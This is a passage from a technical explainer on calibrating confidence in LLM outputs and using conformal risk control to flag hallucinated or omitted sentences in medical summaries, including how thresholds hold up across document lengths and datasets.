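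The responses are long, but each leads to one answer that a program can check, such as a number. The benchmark therefore shows that confidence in a final answer can stay calibrated after pages of reasoning, but not that confidence in a summary with 20 claims can be calibrated. It also leaves out claim-level methods. Comparing final numbers is much easier than deciding whether two summaries agree.

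Recalibration can't help when a model gives nearly every answer the same confidence. Müller and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, often has this effect on token probabilities. Some reasoning models, including Qwen3, largely avoided the problem, but others, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, did not.

Amit and colleagues also found that, in pairs of otherwise identical models, reasoning generally improved calibration (lower ECE) but worsened the ranking of right and wrong elements. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, not to better information about which elements were wrong. Ranking was especially weak among elements of the same output, where many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7.

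### Choosing a threshold from whole documents

Conformal methods avoid the problem of multiplying claim probabilities. They choose a threshold using whole labelled answers or documents, so the data already include any dependence between claims.

One version removes doubtful claims. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it for answers based on retrieved documents. For each labelled answer, the developer finds the lowest threshold above which every claim is true. With 99 labelled answers and a permitted failure rate of 15%, the developer sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the 85th. At least 85% of similar answers will then have no false claim left. An empty answer counts as a success, and Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often left little or nothing useful.

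In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) keep the text and flag suspicious sentences for a clinician to check. They tested the method on five kinds of medical summary written by Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5 labelled each summary sentence as supported by the source or not. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, then rated the support for each sentence five times. The sentence's score is the average of these ratings, with full support counted as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0.

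The system flags every sentence with a score of at most $\lambda$. A document fails if even one hallucinated sentence goes unflagged. If $k(\lambda)$ of the $n$ labelled documents fail at a given threshold, the method chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{k(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted failure rate. This procedure is called conformal risk control. The added 1 treats the next document as if it will fail, to allow for the limited sample. With 350 labelled documents and a target of 15%, at most 51 may fail.

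The next document is guaranteed to have at most a 15% chance of failing, provided it is exchangeable with the labelled ones. This means that shuffling it in among them would make no statistical difference, as when all the documents are random draws from the same hospital's records. The guarantee doesn't require the scores to be calibrated probabilities.

On random splits of each dataset into labelled and test documents, 5.7% to 12.8% of the test documents failed. The system flagged 8% to 24% of the summary sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the hallucinated ones. Bedi and colleagues also tried rejecting whole summaries based on the lowest or average sentence score. To meet the same target, these rules had to reject 28% to 84% of the summaries, including many without a hallucination.

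### Short documents, then long ones

A threshold that works on short summaries can fail on long ones even if the scores are just as good, because a document fails if the system misses a single bad sentence. If each sentence has a 2% chance of being an unflagged hallucination, independently of the others, the chance that a document fails is

$$1-0.98^{5} \approx 0.10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.98^{30} \approx 0.45$$

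for 5 and 30 sentences. A threshold that just meets a 15% target on five-sentence summaries allows a miss rate of about 3.2% per sentence. At 30 sentences, the same rate makes 62% of the documents fail.

Bedi and colleagues test this in an appendix by choosing the threshold on a dataset's shorter documents and applying it to the longer ones, and vice versa. The table shows the share of documents with an unflagged hallucination, for a target of 15%. The summary lengths are estimates based on the numbers of flagged sentences on the random splits.

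| Dataset | Sentences per summary | Random split | Short to long | Long to short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACI-Bench, conversations between doctors and patients | 27 | 12.4% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| MIMIC-BHC, hospital stays | 17 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 10.5% |
| MIMIC-CXR, chest X-ray reports | 5 | 5.9% | 5.2% | 6.4% |
| Priv-DS, private discharge records | 36 | 12.7% | 17.5% | 8.5% |
| SumPubMed, biomedical articles | 13 | 6.9% | 8.0% | 6.9% |

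Only the move from short to long documents on Priv-DS, which has the longest summaries, exceeds the target. MIMIC-BHC shows the same pattern in both directions but stays just under the target. The small changes on the other datasets may be noise, since the paper's table has no confidence intervals.

The effect is much smaller than the jump from 10% to 45% in the example. One reason may be that the long documents in a dataset aren't six times as long as the short ones, but the appendix doesn't give the cutoff between short and long, so the size of the difference is unknown. Hallucinations may also cluster in certain documents, and a document counts as only one failure however many hallucinations the system misses in it.

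This test also avoids most of the scoring problems from earlier sections, because GPT-5-mini is a verifier rather than a probe trained on atomic claims, and it scores one sentence at a time in both short and long summaries. The test therefore mainly shows the effect of having more chances to miss an error. With a probe trained on short facts, the relation between scores and errors could also change.

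The guarantee covers hallucinations as labelled by GPT-5, which adds some uncertainty. Two clinicians checked 46 documents from three of the datasets, and the system had flagged 73 of the 83 sentences they marked as hallucinated, counting each clinician's marks separately. Nobody checked the GPT-5 labels for Priv-DS this way.

### Safety margins and omissions

Bedi and colleagues also look for important source sentences that the summary leaves out. GPT-5-mini scores how important each source sentence is and how well the summary covers it, and the system shows the reader sentences that pass a threshold on both scores. The error is the fraction of a document's omissions that the system fails to show, so missing one of 20 omissions counts as 0.05 instead of a complete failure.

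The length tests never exceeded the 15% target for omissions.

| Dataset | Random split | Short to long | Long to short |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACI-Bench | 5.4% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| MIMIC-BHC | 10.1% | 6.7% | 7.4% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 1.9% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Priv-DS | 9.3% | 7.6% | 9.0% |
| SumPubMed | 7.5% | 8.2% | 6.6% |

This measure is less sensitive to length because a fraction doesn't automatically rise with the number of sentences. However, it can be low even when many documents are incomplete. With thresholds chosen on Priv-DS itself, the system missed an average of 9.1% of a document's omissions, but it missed at least one omission in 93.6% of documents. On MIMIC-CXR, where documents are short and have few omissions, the two figures were 2.0% and 2.6%.

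The team then applied omission thresholds set on one dataset to another. The error stayed within the 15% target in 19 of the 20 transfers and reached 15.5% in the other, from Priv-DS to MIMIC-BHC. This is only limited evidence that thresholds transfer, because the errors before transfer were just 2.1% to 10.3%. The method for omissions is deliberately cautious, since it requires 95% confidence that the true average error is within the target.

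Such a margin can hide a large shift in the error. On ACI-Bench, the error doubled from 5.2% with the dataset's own thresholds to 10.4% with those from MIMIC-CXR, but stayed within the limit. If the original error had been close to 15%, the same proportional change would have taken it to about 30%. The error was higher than with the test dataset's own thresholds in 8 of the 20 transfers and lower in the other 12, but a lower error can simply mean that the system shows the reader more text than necessary.

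The hallucination thresholds can also leave an unintended margin between the failure rate and its target. Five ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1 have only eleven possible averages, so the failure rate can drop sharply from one usable threshold to the next. This may be why the rate was only about 6% to 7% on MIMIC-CXR and SumPubMed, far below the target.

Once the documents change, the formal guarantee based on the labelled documents no longer limits the error rate. The error rate usually didn't exceed the target even then, but the developer needs new labels to measure it.

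Exchangeability can also fail when document length stays the same. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) uses a conformal rule to flag citations that don't support a statement. The rule met its targets on data like the calibration set, but its transfer to other data depended on how difficult the unsupported examples were. A threshold chosen on obvious mismatches may miss subtle ones. Chen and colleagues likewise report that their guarantee did not hold under distribution shifts.

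Even without a shift, the guarantee holds on average across all documents, not for each document length. If 90% of documents have 5 sentences and 10% have 30, the miss rate of 2% per sentence gives an overall failure rate of about 13%. This meets the target, although 45% of the long documents fail. A developer who mainly cares about long documents has to choose the threshold using long documents.

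### Using a weaker score

Conformal risk control works with any score, including one from a probe, but a weaker score makes more work for the reader. With scores from GPT-5-mini, the system met the hallucination target on ACI-Bench and MIMIC-BHC by flagging about 14% of the sentences. With AlignScore, it had to flag 66% on ACI-Bench and 59% on MIMIC-BHC. With scores from the small model Qwen3.5-4B, it had to flag every sentence.

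A probe trained on short answers could have the same problem. In the tests by Stacey and colleagues, SAPLMA ranked news summaries only slightly better than chance after training on question answering. A developer with enough labelled summaries could still choose a threshold that keeps the error rate within the target, but that threshold would probably flag most of the text.
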